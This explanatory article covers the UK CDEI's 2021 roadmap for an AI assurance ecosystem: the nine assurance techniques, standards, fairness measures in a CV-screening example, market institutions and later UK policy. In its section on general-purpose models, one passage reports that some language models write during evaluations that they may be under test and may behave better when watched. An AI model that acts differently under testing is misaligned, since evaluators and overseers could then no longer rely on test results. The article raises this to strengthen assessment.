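# The UK's 2021 Roadmap to an Effective AI Assurance Ecosystem

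## What problem was the 2021 roadmap meant to solve?

AI assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system is trustworthy. Like an auditor of company accounts or a safety tester of aircraft parts, an assessor examines the system against a benchmark and reports to the people who must decide whether to rely on it. On 8 December 2021 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), an expert body inside the UK government, published *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem*, a plan for turning this work into an industry. The CDEI used "ecosystem" to mean the developers, buyers, assessors, regulators, standards bodies and researchers who together make assurance possible.

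In its launch-day blog post, *Enabling trustworthy innovation by assuring AI systems* (2021), the CDEI gave examples of the failures that concerned it: recruitment tools that favoured men because of biased training data, healthcare systems that gave unsafe treatment recommendations, and vehicle vision systems that struggled in low light or with partly hidden road signs. It expected such cases to make organisations hesitant to use AI and the public wary of automated decisions. In a business survey available to the CDEI, over a fifth of organisations that did not yet use AI but planned to named uncertainty about regulation and legal responsibility as a barrier. Assurance can ease that concern only where the law is clear enough to check a system against.

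### The CDEI and its documents

The government announced the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) in the Autumn Budget of 2017, with a mandate to enable ethical innovation in AI and data. According to its two-year review, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021), it grew from 3 staff in 2018 to 46 in 2021 and had a budget of £4.5 million for 2021/22. It sat within the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. A government answer on Parallel Parliament describes it as a team of civil servants with an expert advisory board. On 10 September 2021 the minister John Whittingdale gave it the primary job of putting the government's data and AI policy into practice. In the same statement, which the UK Parliament published as *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021), he declined to give the CDEI a statutory basis. It could therefore advise, convene and run pilots, but it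 had no legal power to require anyone to buy assurance or accept the results.

The CDEI started a programme on assurance in 2020, and in November of that year its review of bias in algorithmic decision-making called for industry standards and professional services to help organisations address bias. The Committee on Standards in Public Life was also asking for better coordination, according to the CDEI's press release, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation publishes world first roadmap*. In September 2021, the UK government's *National AI Strategy* included publication of the roadmap among its actions for the next three months, and a White Paper on governing and regulating AI among its longer-term ones. Chris Philp, the technology minister who wrote the roadmap's foreword, presented assurance as a market-based complement to formal regulation.

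Three documents came out together. The short version of the roadmap, for decision makers, contains the vision and six priority areas for action. The extended version, also titled *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), adds the reasoning, examples and a discussion of what assurance cannot do. The companion AI assurance guide explains to practitioners how to deliver assurance.

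The CDEI reviewed the literature and the existing market, compared mature assurance systems in other fields, and held interviews and workshops with researchers and practitioners. It also drew on pilots. The CDEI's blog post *The need for effective AI assurance* (April 2021) describes four that a University College London team carried out with companies, as well as the CDEI's own work with public bodies on recruitment, policing and defence. The extended version contains no results from the pilots, so it's hard to tell how far they shaped the conclusions. Most of the argument it presents is an analogy with other industries, which had this problem and built institutions to deal with it, as AI could too.

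### Trust and trustworthiness

The roadmap argues that AI brings its benefits only if organisations use it and the public accepts it, both of which require some trust. But people's trust in a system may not match how trustworthy it is. They may rely on a system that doesn't deserve their trust, which the CDEI called misplaced trust, and the system may then cause harm. Or they may refuse to use a system that works well, which is unjustified mistrust, and miss out on its benefits. The CDEI warned that a country could have both problems at once.

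If that is right, raising public trust in all AI is the wrong aim, since more trust in a bad system means more harm. The CDEI wanted justified trust, meaning trust in something that deserves it. In its PDF edition of the short version, a footnote at this point cites *A Question of Trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill's 2002 Reith Lectures.

There are two obstacles. The first, which the CDEI called the information problem, is that someone has to find out reliably and consistently whether a system is trustworthy. This is harder for AI than for most software. It is difficult to trace a complex system's outputs to their causes, or to say who is accountable for an autonomous one. A system that operates at scale may also cross social settings and national borders where people disagree about what it should do. Buyers usually know much less than the developer and often lack the expertise to check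 the developer's claims.

Another problem was communication. Evidence has to get from the engineers who gather it to the people who must decide, at a level of detail those people can use. The CDEI's April post compared this with buying a supermarket ready meal. Shoppers rely on common food safety standards, information about the ingredients, and checks further up the supply chain that they never see, rather than testing the meal for bacteria themselves.

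The two problems need solving together. Even good evidence won't reduce mistrust if nobody outside the laboratory understands it. Communication without evidence is arguably worse, because it can raise trust in a system that doesn't merit it. The extended version warns that developers may soothe people with empty explanations.

### The five elements of an assurance engagement

To tackle both problems, the CDEI borrowed a structure from accounting, where it found the clearest statement of what a robust assurance process requires. An engagement is a single assurance job, from the agreement to examine something through to the report, and it has five elements. As an invented example, suppose a hospital is considering a tool that reads chest X-rays and flags possible lung cancer.

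Assurance requires three parties. When a hospital is considering an AI tool, for example, the supplier is the responsible party, which answers for the tool. The executive who will sign the contract is the assurance user, who must decide whether to rely on the tool. An outside testing firm is the practitioner, which examines the tool and reports its findings.

These parties have to agree on the subject matter, which is the aspect of the system or organisation that the practitioner will assess. It must be identifiable and open to consistent measurement or evaluation. For example, the parties could ask what share of lung cancers an AI tool catches on X-rays of a particular hospital's adult patients, rather than whether the tool is any good.

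The next element is suitable criteria, the benchmarks for judging the subject matter. The hospital might require the tool to flag at least 90% of cancers later confirmed by biopsy and to raise false alarms for no more than 10% of patients without cancer. If nobody sets such thresholds in advance, two competent assessors can reach opposite verdicts on the same results.

The evidence must be sufficient in quantity, and it must be appropriate, meaning relevant and reliable. Suppose the tool catches 19 of the 20 cancers in a test set. It scores 95%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 75% to nearly 100%, so the hospital can't tell whether the tool meets its 90% requirement. If the tool catches 380 of 400, the score is the same, but the interval narrows to roughly 93% to 97%, which is above the requirement. Even a test on 400 cancers would not be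 appropriate evidence if the supplier had already used the images for training, because the result would be a poor guide to the tool's performance on new patients.

Finally, the practitioner states a conclusion based on the evidence. The practitioner might conclude that the tool met both thresholds on images from the radiology department, but that there were too few images from portable machines on the wards to judge its performance on those. This is much narrower than concluding that "the tool is safe". It doesn't cover whether the supplier will monitor the tool after the sale, or whether radiologists will come to rely on it too heavily. Those are different subject matters with their own criteria and evidence, which is one reason the extended version covers nine assurance techniques and recommends no single test.

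### Who should do the checking

There are three kinds of assurance, depending on who provides it. The supplier provides first-party assurance when it tests its own tool. The hospital provides second-party assurance when it tests a tool it is buying or using. A body independent of both provides third-party assurance.

The CDEI thought that first- and second-party assurance would often be too weak to justify trust because of business interests. A supplier wants the sale, so even if it doesn't lie, the hospital can't be confident that its report faithfully reflects the tool. The CDEI observed that many existing assurance services concentrated on whatever most affected a company's reputation, and that companies could commission checks selectively to look good, which is known as ethics washing. A hospital's own check avoids the supplier's bias, but the hospital may lack the specialists to do it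 well. Once the hospital has paid for the tool, patients and regulators also have some reason to want more than its word.

The CDEI still saw value in self-assessment. Banks check the mathematical models they depend on in-house, a function known as model risk management, which the CDEI called crucial. In an earlier post, *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021), it argued that independent third parties are essential for judging whether a system meets a set standard. Outsiders can also contribute expertise on open-ended questions, such as what harm a system might do in one particular hospital, but there independence is not strictly necessary. On that view, internal and independent checks support each other, as a developer first looks for its own problems and an outside body then tests the results.

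The extended version also describes the limits of independence. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave their highest rating to securities built on risky mortgages. The agencies were third parties, but the issuers paid them. An AI assessor paid by the supplier could be similarly tempted to favour it. The assessor may also lack the access it needs, because companies may withhold models and data to protect trade secrets. Even a well-paid assessor with full access could apply a benchmark that the buyer doesn't care about, so the CDEI held that the assurance user has to set the criteria or at least agree to them.

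### Four groups of actors

A single assurance engagement needs three parties, but many more help create the conditions for it, for example by defining an acceptable error rate or vouching for the testing firm. The CDEI sorted the people and bodies involved into four groups.

| Group | Who belongs to it | What its members need |
|---|---|---|
| AI supply chain | Developers, executives who buy or deploy systems, frontline users, people whom the systems affect | Clear rules for developers, evidence from suppliers for buyers, and enough understanding for affected people to exercise their rights |
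| Assurance providers | Independent auditors and certification bodies, internal assurance teams | Agreed standards, and reliable evidence from those who build and deploy systems |
| Independent research and oversight | Academic researchers, journalists, activists | Access to systems and documents, and clear rules on disclosure |
| Supporting structures | Government, regulators, standards bodies, professional and accreditation bodies | Legal mandates, skills, resources and technical consensus |

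These groups depend on one another. The testing firm in the hospital case can't give a verdict that others will accept until a standards body has settled how to measure accuracy, and the hospital can't easily tell a good firm from a bad one until an accreditation body has checked the firm. Patients receive assurance but don't supply any. In the extended version's table of roles, every other actor has some part in demonstrating that a system is trustworthy, but the entry for affected individuals is "N/A".

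The groups also want different things. In *User needs for AI assurance* (2021), another of its April posts, the CDEI described developers and executives who both want fair and safe outcomes but would each prefer the other to be accountable. The supplier of the X-ray tool can say that the hospital is responsible for using it properly, while the hospital can say that the supplier is responsible for making it work. The CDEI concluded that both may be responsible, and that regulators had not yet given the guidance needed to settle the question.

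### The five-year vision

The CDEI's vision was that the UK would have "a thriving and effective AI assurance ecosystem within the next 5 years", which puts the deadline in December 2026. Established professional services firms and start-ups would sell assurance services and, together with public sector assurance bodies, independently verify whether AI systems do what they are claimed to do, in the way claimed. The CDEI thought the UK was well placed for this because of its strengths in law, professional services and standards. For example, the international standards for information security (ISO/IEC 27001) and quality management (ISO 9001) both grew out of British standards.

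The CDEI compared the potential size of AI assurance with that of the UK cyber security industry, which in 2019 employed 43,000 full-time workers and contributed nearly £4 billion to the economy. If AI assurance grew in the same way, it could be worth "multiple billions". The extended version also draws a comparison with data assurance, citing research for the Open Data Institute that found 890 firms with 30,000 staff already working in that field in the UK. Of those firms, 58% had incorporated within the previous ten years.

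The £4 billion figure covers the whole cyber security industry, although the CDEI's press release called it "the £4 billion cyber assurance industry". Much of what that industry sells is protection, such as firewalls and monitoring, and only part is checking other people's systems. Companies may also have less reason to pay for AI assurance than for cyber security. A company that neglects cyber security risks its own money and data, whereas the harm from an unchecked AI system may fall on a job applicant or a patient. The CDEI set a date for its vision but no measure of success, because it attached no figures to "thriving" or "effective".

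## Which assurance techniques does the roadmap describe, and when does each work?

In the extended version of the roadmap, the CDEI described nine assurance techniques and placed them on a spectrum according to how objectively an assessor can measure the subject matter. For example, one of the firms the CDEI envisioned might ask residents how a council's new AI system could harm them, while another might prove a theorem about the system's code.

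The roadmap describes a spectrum of assurance techniques. Impact assessment is at one end, for harms that are uncertain, open to dispute and still in the future. Formal verification is at the other end. It is a mathematical proof that a system meets a requirement, and it works only if someone can state the requirement exactly. The spectrum doesn't rank techniques by quality. For example, formal verification can't be used to decide whether a city should use facial recognition at all.

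In April 2021, before the roadmap, the CDEI had a simpler scheme that divided assurance into two families. Compliance assurance, which compares a system with an existing standard, included formal verification, compliance audit, certification and accreditation. Risk assurance, an open-ended inquiry into how a system works and what harm it might do, included impact assessment, impact evaluation, bias audit, and ongoing testing such as red teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail as an adversary would. The CDEI complained that people were expecting too much of audits and were making the work complex and burdensome by using impact assessments to settle questions of compliance.

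The CDEI found people using the word "audit" for two unrelated activities. An audit in the accounting sense checks records and conduct against rules. A bias audit developed from experiments on discrimination, in which researchers submitted two equally good CVs, one under a white British-sounding name and the other under a South Asian-sounding name, and compared the responses.

### The nine techniques

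| Technique | What the assessor examines, and when | Criteria | What the result can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Likely effects on people, rights or the environment, before use | A questionnaire or framework, plus judgement | Which harms people foresaw and how they plan to limit them | Harms that nobody thought of |
| Impact evaluation | Actual effects, after the system is in use | The earlier forecast, or a comparison without the system | What changed in practice | The cause of the change, if there is no fair comparison |
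| Risk assessment | Threats to the organisation, such as damage to its reputation, before and during use | The risks that the organisation will accept | Which risks to deal with first | Harms to others that cost the organisation nothing |
| Bias audit | Inputs and outputs for different groups, once the system runs | A chosen measure of bias | The size of a gap between groups | Whether the gap is unfair |
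| Compliance audit | Records, procedures and conduct, at any stage | Laws, regulations or internal policies | Whether the organisation followed the rules | Whether the rules are good enough |
| Certification | A product, service, organisation or person, at a given date | A published standard | That an independent body found the standard met | Anything outside the standard, or later changes |
| Conformity assessment | A product, service or system, before it enters the market | Specified requirements | Whether it met them | How it behaves in uses that the requirements don't cover |
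| Performance testing | Outputs on test data, before and during use | A numerical benchmark | How well the system did on those data | Whether the benchmark suits the purpose |
| Formal verification | Code or a mathematical description of the system, usually before use | An exactly stated property | That the property holds in every case the proof covers | Whether it was the right property to prove |

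The techniques overlap. For example, conformity assessment can include testing and certification, and a bias audit is partly a performance test that compares groups.

The CDEI illustrated impact assessment with Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that federal departments must complete for automated decision systems. In 2021 it had 48 questions about risk and 33 about mitigation. By October 2025 it had 65 and 41, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The answers to the risk questions add up to a score of at most 169, and the system's percentage of that maximum determines which of four impact levels it is assigned. A system that scores 90, or 53%, is at Level III, "high impact". If its mitigation measures earn at least 60 of the 75 available points, the department deducts 15% from the risk score, which lowers it to 76.5, or 45%, and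 moves the system to Level II. With fewer than 60 points, the system stays at Level III, where the rules on matters such as peer review and human involvement can be stricter.

Scoring makes the departments' judgements easier to compare, but the scores and weights are still judgements. Oddly, departments that don't know the answer to a question are told to choose the option with the lowest score. On a risk question, this means an unknown risk is scored as a low one.

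The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance* (2023) found no standard process or shared vocabulary for assessing risks or impacts, although most methods involve identifying and prioritising risks, planning mitigations, and monitoring and communicating the results. The CDEI distinguished risk assessment from impact assessment by who bears the harm. It defined risk assessment as identifying whatever might disrupt the business carrying it out. An employer could therefore assess risks thoroughly while paying little attention to the applicants it rejects.

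A single score from performance testing can hide lower accuracy for some groups. The UK government's *Responsible AI in Recruitment* (2024) gives an illustrative example of an employer buying a tool that transcribes interviews. The supplier reports 97% accuracy for native English speakers. On a sample that includes non-native speakers, the tool gets 95% of the words right, and the employer buys it because human transcribers manage 90%. But if native speakers account for four-fifths of the words in the sample, and the tool still gets 97% of those right, its accuracy for everyone else is only 87%, below the human benchmark.

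### Standards as criteria

An assurance technique needs criteria, and the CDEI wanted many of these to come from technical standards. These are mostly voluntary documents that experts agree through bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The CDEI regarded the AI "audits" of 2021 as closer to advisory work because, without common standards, they relied heavily on the auditor's judgement. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) stated more bluntly that without standards "we have advice, not assurance".

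The roadmap distinguishes four kinds of standards. Foundational standards define terms. Process standards describe how an organisation should manage its work; ISO/IEC 42001, still a draft in 2021, does this for AI. Measurement standards explain how to calculate something, such as a model's error rate, and performance standards set the pass mark. For the hospital's X-ray tool, a measurement standard would define how to calculate the share of cancers the tool catches, and a performance standard might require 90%.

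The CDEI put process and measurement standards ahead of pass marks. People can't agree on a pass mark until they agree on what to measure, and even then the right level depends on the use, since a medical tool needs to be far more accurate than most others. Bias was the CDEI's main example. Researchers had proposed so many measures of it that practitioners struggled to tell what a given tool was measuring. The CDEI wanted standards bodies to settle on a smaller set and leave regulators, industry bodies or buyers to decide how much bias was acceptable in each context. Even competing measurement standards would help, because auditors could state which one they had used.

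For process standards, the CDEI pointed to early sustainability certification, which concentrated on farming practices because they are easier to observe than a farm's effects on the environment. In the short version of the roadmap, the CDEI also gave priority to standards for risk management. However, an inspector who checks only farming practices won't notice if the river gets dirtier. Similarly, a buyer can learn little about whether a particular product works from a certificate for the company's AI management. The CDEI accepted this and wanted checks on both outcomes and processes.

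Barrance, Kazim and colleagues (2022), in *Overview and commentary of the CDEI's extended roadmap*, worried that standards take a long time to write and that newer technology may overtake them. All six worked at Holistic AI, an assurance firm that the roadmap uses as an example, so they had a commercial interest in a market that didn't wait for standards. Their point still seems right to me for technical benchmarks, which date quickly, but less so for management standards, which depend less on the type of model.

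### A hypothetical case: screening CVs

Suppose an employer buys a tool that shortlists job applicants from their CVs. It picks 120 of 400 men (30%) and 80 of 400 women (20%), so the women's selection rate is two-thirds of the men's. An auditor who compares selection rates, a measure known as demographic parity, will report a large gap.

Another auditor looks only at applicants who are qualified for the job. The tool shortlists 105 of the 150 qualified men and 70 of the 100 qualified women, which is 70% of each. On this measure, called equal opportunity, there is no gap.

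Both auditors calculated correctly. They disagree because 37.5% of the men in the pool are qualified but only 25% of the women are. To shortlist 120 women as well as 120 men, the tool would have to include at least 20 women whom the employer considers unqualified. A third measure, equalised odds, also compares the shortlisting rates of unqualified applicants, which are 6% for men and 3.3% for women. A UK government policy paper describes a team that applied all three measures to FinBERT, a language model for financial text, to compare its treatment of the Global North and Global South.

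The employer and the auditor should therefore agree on a measure before they see the results. They must also ask where the label "qualified" came from. Suppose it reflects the opinions of past managers, who wrongly marked 50 qualified women as unqualified. If the tool shortlisted those women as rarely as the others marked unqualified, it shortlisted about 72 of the 150 qualified women, or 48%, compared with 70% of the qualified men. The results for men and women looked equal only because the label was biased. An auditor can't detect that with any formula without better information about the applicants, which is why the CDEI expected bias audits to keep using context and judgement.

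Other techniques would answer different questions about the same tool:

- An impact assessment before the purchase might ask who else could lose out, such as disabled applicants or people with gaps in their careers. A risk assessment would add the employer's own exposure to discrimination claims.
- A performance test would show that the tool misses 75 of the 250 qualified applicants. Neither of the first two bias measures reveals this, because the tool misses men and women at the same rate.
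- A compliance audit could check whether the employer had done the data protection assessment that the law requires.
- A conformity assessment could test the tool against specified requirements before it went on sale, and certification could give buyers an independent statement that it met a standard, if suitable ones existed.
- Formal verification might prove that changing the entry for "sex" never changes an applicant's score. The proof could be perfectly valid while the tool marked down any CV that mentioned a women's football team.

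An impact evaluation would come later and look at who got interviews and jobs. It needs records that employers may not keep. *Fairness, bias and discrimination*, by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, describes an employer whose chat-based tool rated candidates green, amber or red. A red rating didn't necessarily rule a candidate out, but the employer didn't track how often its staff offered jobs to candidates rated red, so it had no simple way to find out how often they overruled the tool.

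### How assurance can mislead

The CDEI warned against certifying a system when there is no agreed standard. The certificate would then rest on the certifier's opinion, and would either give buyers false confidence or fail to convince them. One of the roadmap's own examples comes close to this problem. The Responsible Artificial Intelligence Institute's certification scheme is based on five broad principles, including fairness and accountability, so its value depends on the measurable requirements that its operators derive from them.

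An assessor can estimate the chance that a system will harm society, but can't honestly promise that it won't. The CDEI thought that such a promise could increase the harm, because people would prepare less carefully for unforeseen effects.

A system can also pass a test that measures the wrong thing. According to the CDEI, most accidents involving software come from flawed requirements rather than errors in coding or testing. If the CV tool has to match past managers' choices 95% of the time, it can pass even if those managers favoured men. The CDEI therefore wanted impact and risk assessments alongside performance tests, to check that the requirements made sense. It also warned that spending months on an open-ended assessment is wasteful when an accepted test already exists.

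Computer Weekly reported a warning from the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, that poorly designed audits may distract from the harms they should prevent, or even excuse them. So it matters how well each assurance technique works in practice. The CDEI gave definitions and examples of its nine techniques, but no empirical evidence that they are usable or effective. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) makes such evidence a design requirement for an assurance framework.

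### How the list changed

In June 2023 the CDEI and the trade body techUK published a collection of case studies, which now appears as the *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which the CDEI had become part of. The portfolio's introduction lists eight techniques, leaving out risk assessment. A table of when to use each one also has a column for "other ongoing testing", marked "yes" at all seven stages from scoping to retirement. The omission of risk assessment may not mean much, since it is one of eleven categories in the search filter of the UK government's *AI assurance techniques*, along with new ones such as data assurance and assurance warranties.

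DSIT's *Introduction* of February 2024 lists six techniques. Certification and performance testing no longer have their own entries, but both appear as parts of conformity assessment. Impact evaluation is missing. Risk assessment is back, and now covers bias, privacy and malicious use as well as the organisation's reputation. The UK government called the list a sample, so it didn't formally abandon the techniques it left out. It also added a fifth kind of standard, for interfaces and architecture, covering, for example, how systems exchange data.

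### General-purpose models and agents

Most of the roadmap's examples are systems with a specific task, such as deciding on a loan or supporting a medical device. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, such as drafting contracts and screening CVs. When it works as an agent, using tools such as a browser or an email account, it also chooses many of the steps. An assessor therefore can't list all its uses in advance, let alone set criteria for each.

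One option is to assess the application instead of the model. The 2024 *Introduction* makes this distinction, giving GPT-4 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as a system built on it. If the employer's CV tool runs on a general-purpose model, an auditor can still compare the shortlisting rates of 400 men and 400 women. But the result applies only to one version of the model with one set of instructions, so an update by the supplier could make it out of date. If the tool is an agent that also looks up applicants online and emails them, the shortlisting rates cover only a small part of what it might do.

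Developers also need to examine the model before they know how people will use it. At this stage, the most useful checks are more open-ended than most of the roadmap's nine techniques. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) describes assessments that range from a broad search for possible harms, through a review of harms in a set taxonomy, to a close test of one specific harm. The broad search can find problems nobody had thought to list. Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, also counts open-ended evaluation of capabilities and impacts after deployment as part of assurance. Red teaming would suit this stage and was in the CDEI's April 2021 scheme, but it isn't one of the nine techniques.

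An assurance case could bring such evidence together. The ICO's *Annexe 5* describes it as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that a system has the qualities it needs. For example, a developer might claim that an agent can't send applicants' data outside the company, and support the claim with the agent's access permissions and the results of attempts to make it send the data. When the agent gets a new tool, the developer can see which arguments no longer hold.

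All of these tests assume that a system behaves the same way in use as it does under test. The CDEI knew that this assumption could fail, and cited Volkswagen, which programmed its cars to show false emissions figures during tests. A language model may detect a test without being programmed to, and some recent models have written during evaluations that they might be under test. If a model behaves better when its situation looks like a test, good results are weaker evidence of how it behaves in use, and assessors need more evidence from real use. Impact evaluation is meant to supply that evidence, but it is the technique missing from the 2024 list.

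## What market and institutions did it call for, and how did UK policy take this up?

Assurance techniques are of little use if nobody pays for them or if buyers can't tell careful assessors from careless ones. In 2021 the CDEI thought the UK had the elements it needed for AI assurance, but that they were fragmented. Developers and professional services firms, for example, were discussing assurance separately and in different terms. The roadmap named six areas that had to develop together: demand, the market, standards, professionalisation, regulation and independent research.

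### The six areas

Demand for assurance was limited in 2021 and came mostly from organisations worried about their reputation. The CDEI wanted everyone who builds, buys or uses AI to work out which risks they are responsible for and to ask for evidence about each. Regulators and professional bodies would help by publishing guidance on the main concerns. The CDEI expected the strongest motive in most industries to be organisations' desire to know that the system works.

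More demand for assurance could still be the wrong kind, so the CDEI warned about ethics washing. For example, a lender that fears headlines about discrimination might commission a bias audit of its loan model and publish the good result, but never ask anyone to test the model's security or its accuracy in a recession. Even if the audit is accurate, customers will overestimate how thoroughly the model has been checked, because the lender chose what to test. According to the CDEI, this happens because companies gain more from looking trustworthy than from paying someone to find faults. It proposed defining assurance requirements across the whole range of risks, in regulation or elsewhere, and holding organisations to them, which a purely voluntary market would struggle to do.

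The market was young and fragmented, and it mostly served developers. The CDEI wanted large and small independent firms to compete in it, because few buyers could afford their own data scientists, auditors and risk specialists. It made government, regulators and the private sector jointly responsible for shaping the market, with no single body in charge. According to its work programme, the CDEI's own contribution was to publish the assurance guide and bring practitioners together.

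The CDEI found plenty of activity on standards, but too little of it on the management and measurement standards that it wanted standards bodies to prioritise.

The CDEI saw no clear direction for professionalisation, which means setting the ethics, skills, certification and registration expected of people who do assurance. It wanted existing bodies to "check the checkers" through accreditation, in which a body, in the UK usually the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS), vouches for the certifiers that assess companies. Professional bodies could also charter individuals, as they do with accountants. The CDEI thought it was too early to pick a model, but suggested starting by accrediting particular certification schemes, because each requires agreement on only one standard, while accrediting a firm for all its assurance work requires agreement in many areas. It didn't want accreditation to be compulsory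 everywhere, because that could keep new firms out. It promised a forum with UKAS, the British Computer Society, the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, and the Financial Reporting Council.

The ICO was already developing a framework for auditing AI, and the medicines regulator was updating its rules on software used as a medical device, but other regulators had little capacity or expertise. The CDEI wanted all of them to turn their concerns into "assurable" guidelines, meaning ones that an assessor can check. For example, "report selection rates by sex every year" is much easier to check than "treat applicants fairly". Regulators would also decide when to inspect a system themselves and when to rely on outside assessors, which would free their staff for risky or novel cases.

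Independent researchers had already uncovered some of the best-known faults in AI. The CDEI cited Joy Buolamwini, whose research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology exposed racial and gender bias in AI services from companies including Microsoft, IBM and Amazon. But researchers had weak links with industry, and the CDEI asked companies to give them more access.

The roadmap took cyber security as its model. Under responsible disclosure, a researcher who finds a security flaw reports it to the company through an agreed route and usually gives the company time to fix it before publishing. Some companies pay for these reports through schemes known as bug bounties. In a footnote, the CDEI cited Twitter's bounty challenge of July 2021, which applied the idea to algorithmic bias.

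The analogy has limits. A researcher can usually prove a security flaw by exploiting it, but a company can dispute whether a gap between two groups is unfair. The company also decides how much of the system to open up and which findings earn a reward. The CDEI asked for research that was "solution-focused" and relevant to industry, which suits people who build testing tools better than people who think a product shouldn't exist. It looked to journalists and activists to question whether a product should exist.

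### How an assurance system can fail

The CDEI described five tensions that an assurance system can manage but not remove:

- Regulators may need specific rules to enforce, while ministers hold back. They may fear setting the bar too low too early, or think that a matter such as fairness belongs partly to individual judgement.
- Governments, regulators, developers and buyers weigh risk against innovation differently.
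- Developers and the executives who buy from them would each prefer the other to be accountable.
- If a company reveals a lot about how its system works, people can adjust their inputs to get the result they want. A job applicant might learn which words a CV filter rewards.
- People affected by a system want to hear that it makes good decisions, and its operators want to tell them so. The result can be empty reassurance.

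According to the CDEI, these tensions explain why even mature systems fail. Its two examples were Volkswagen's rigged emissions tests, which the US Environmental Protection Agency exposed, and the pre-2008 credit ratings of mortgage securities, which did not account for the risk that many of the loans would default together.

Neither example fits the list very well. The tension about gaming concerns members of the public who outwit a system, whereas Volkswagen was the company being tested. None of the five tensions is about who pays the assessor, which was a weakness of the rating agencies. The CDEI did mention conflicts of interest when it introduced the list, but didn't develop the point there.

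The Roadmap's safeguards, spread across the document, included continuing scrutiny instead of a "set-and-forget" testing regime, and no reliance on any single type of actor. Accreditation bodies would check assessors, buyers would agree the criteria, and independent researchers would monitor the assurance services themselves. These measures would help in a case like Volkswagen's, since measuring emissions on the road can expose a car designed to cheat laboratory tests.

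The roadmap's measures are weaker against the conflict of interest, which they reduce but don't resolve. Suppose a supplier can choose among three accredited assessors. Accreditation should have kept out incompetent and openly biased assessors, but the supplier can still pick the most lenient of the three, and all three know it. Competition, which the CDEI wanted, makes switching easier. A stronger remedy would be to let the buyer or a regulator choose the assessor, or to have suppliers pay into a common fund that assigns one, but the CDEI proposed neither as a general rule. Inspection by regulators avoids the problem, but the CDEI thought that regulators alone could never meet the demand.

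### What the government was already planning

Much of what followed the roadmap would probably have happened without it. The National AI Strategy of September 2021 had already announced a pilot of an AI Standards Hub, and the CDEI only promised to support it. The Hub launched in 2022 and gives organisations practical tools for using technical standards and helping to write them.

The strategy also included the White Paper on AI regulation, and the minister's foreword to the roadmap already announced that the White Paper would "highlight the role of assurance". The CDEI had been making the case for assurance for some time. For example, *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act highlights the need for an effective AI assurance ecosystem*, which it published in May 2021, argued that the EU's planned conformity assessments would need such an ecosystem. The CDEI probably influenced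 the White Paper, but the roadmap didn't prompt the decision to highlight assurance, which ministers had already made.

The roadmap's effect is much clearer in the CDEI's own follow-up work. In March and April 2022, the technology minister hosted two roundtables, one with AI developers and one with assurance providers. The CDEI then held a symposium with techUK, interviewed people in industry and surveyed three sectors. It published the results that December in *Industry temperature check* (2022). The survey asked respondents to pick the three most pressing barriers to assurance in their sector, and the CDEI ranked the answers by priority. A dash means the survey didn't identify the barrier in that sector.

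| Barrier | Recruitment | Finance | Connected and automated vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge or skills | High | High | High |
| Lack of demand | High | Medium | High |
| Lack of awareness of assurance techniques | Medium | High | Low |
| Lack of signposted good practice | – | High | High |
| Regulatory uncertainty | – | High | Low |
| No means of recognising assurance work | – | Low | High |

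The survey had only 41 respondents across the three sectors, and the CDEI suspected that the gaps for recruitment reflected a small sample, though its own text on recruitment describes regulatory uncertainty as a key barrier. The people who came to the events had probably also thought about assurance more than most businesses had. Many of them said it gives companies a competitive edge, yet lack of demand ranked high in two of the three sectors. If even this group saw little demand, there was probably less among other businesses.

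Recruitment firms often bought AI tools and assumed the supplier had done the necessary checks. Many didn't know they might have to monitor the tools themselves. In the vehicle sector, respondents complained that relevant standards weren't available, although a public database listed more than 175. The CDEI blamed a lack of awareness, but some of those standards may not have met respondents' needs.

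Participants also wanted certification or accreditation of assurance providers, because they doubted the consistency of the services on offer. They hesitated to spend money on techniques that later regulation might make irrelevant. Companies were therefore waiting for rules before they bought assurance, which was awkward for a government that hoped the assurance market would let it avoid writing some detailed rules.

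The CDEI responded mostly by providing information. It pointed companies to an online course developed with the Alan Turing Institute and to its existing recruitment guidance, and promised a collection of case studies. The CDEI's *From Roadmap to Reality* (2022) presented that collection as a response to demand for signposted guidance and as a way to carry the roadmap forward. The collection became the 2023 Portfolio, so the Portfolio is one of the few products that clearly came from the roadmap. The Portfolio helped with awareness and examples of good practice, but did not directly address regulatory uncertainty or the quality of providers.

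### Assurance in the White Paper

The government's March 2023 White Paper set five principles for AI: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and ways to contest decisions and obtain redress. Existing regulators would apply these within their own fields, at first without a new legal duty to do so. The government later said that the principles describe "what" AI systems must achieve, while assurance and technical standards help organisations work out "how". The RAI Institute's *Understanding the UK's White Paper on AI Regulation* quotes the White Paper's list of assurance techniques: impact assessment, audit, performance testing and formal verification. Lewis Silkin's *UK Government adopts pro-innovation regulatory approach in new AI White Paper* (2023) noted that the government also saw the assurance market as an opportunity for growth.

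The UK government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* gave assurance a particular role for foundation models, which developers train on vast amounts of data and others adapt to many tasks. A few companies supply these models and many more build products on them, so companies have to pass evidence down the supply chain. But the government thought it premature to regulate foundation models specifically, and it put off changing how the law divides responsibility between the companies in the chain. This left a gap in the roadmap's plan, because the CDEI had expected companies to buy assurance once they understood what they were accountable for, and that was still partly unsettled.

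The government received 409 written responses to its consultation. Its official reply, DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (February 2024), reports that many respondents praised the Hub and the CDEI's work on assurance. Respondents also wanted third parties to verify AI models, through measures such as bias audits and certification, and a small number asked for legal requirements on high-risk uses. Most agreed that a statutory duty to have regard to the principles would strengthen regulators' mandates, which reflected the tension the CDEI had identified between regulators and a hands-off government. DSIT kept the non-statutory approach for the time being, saying that it preferred the flexibility.

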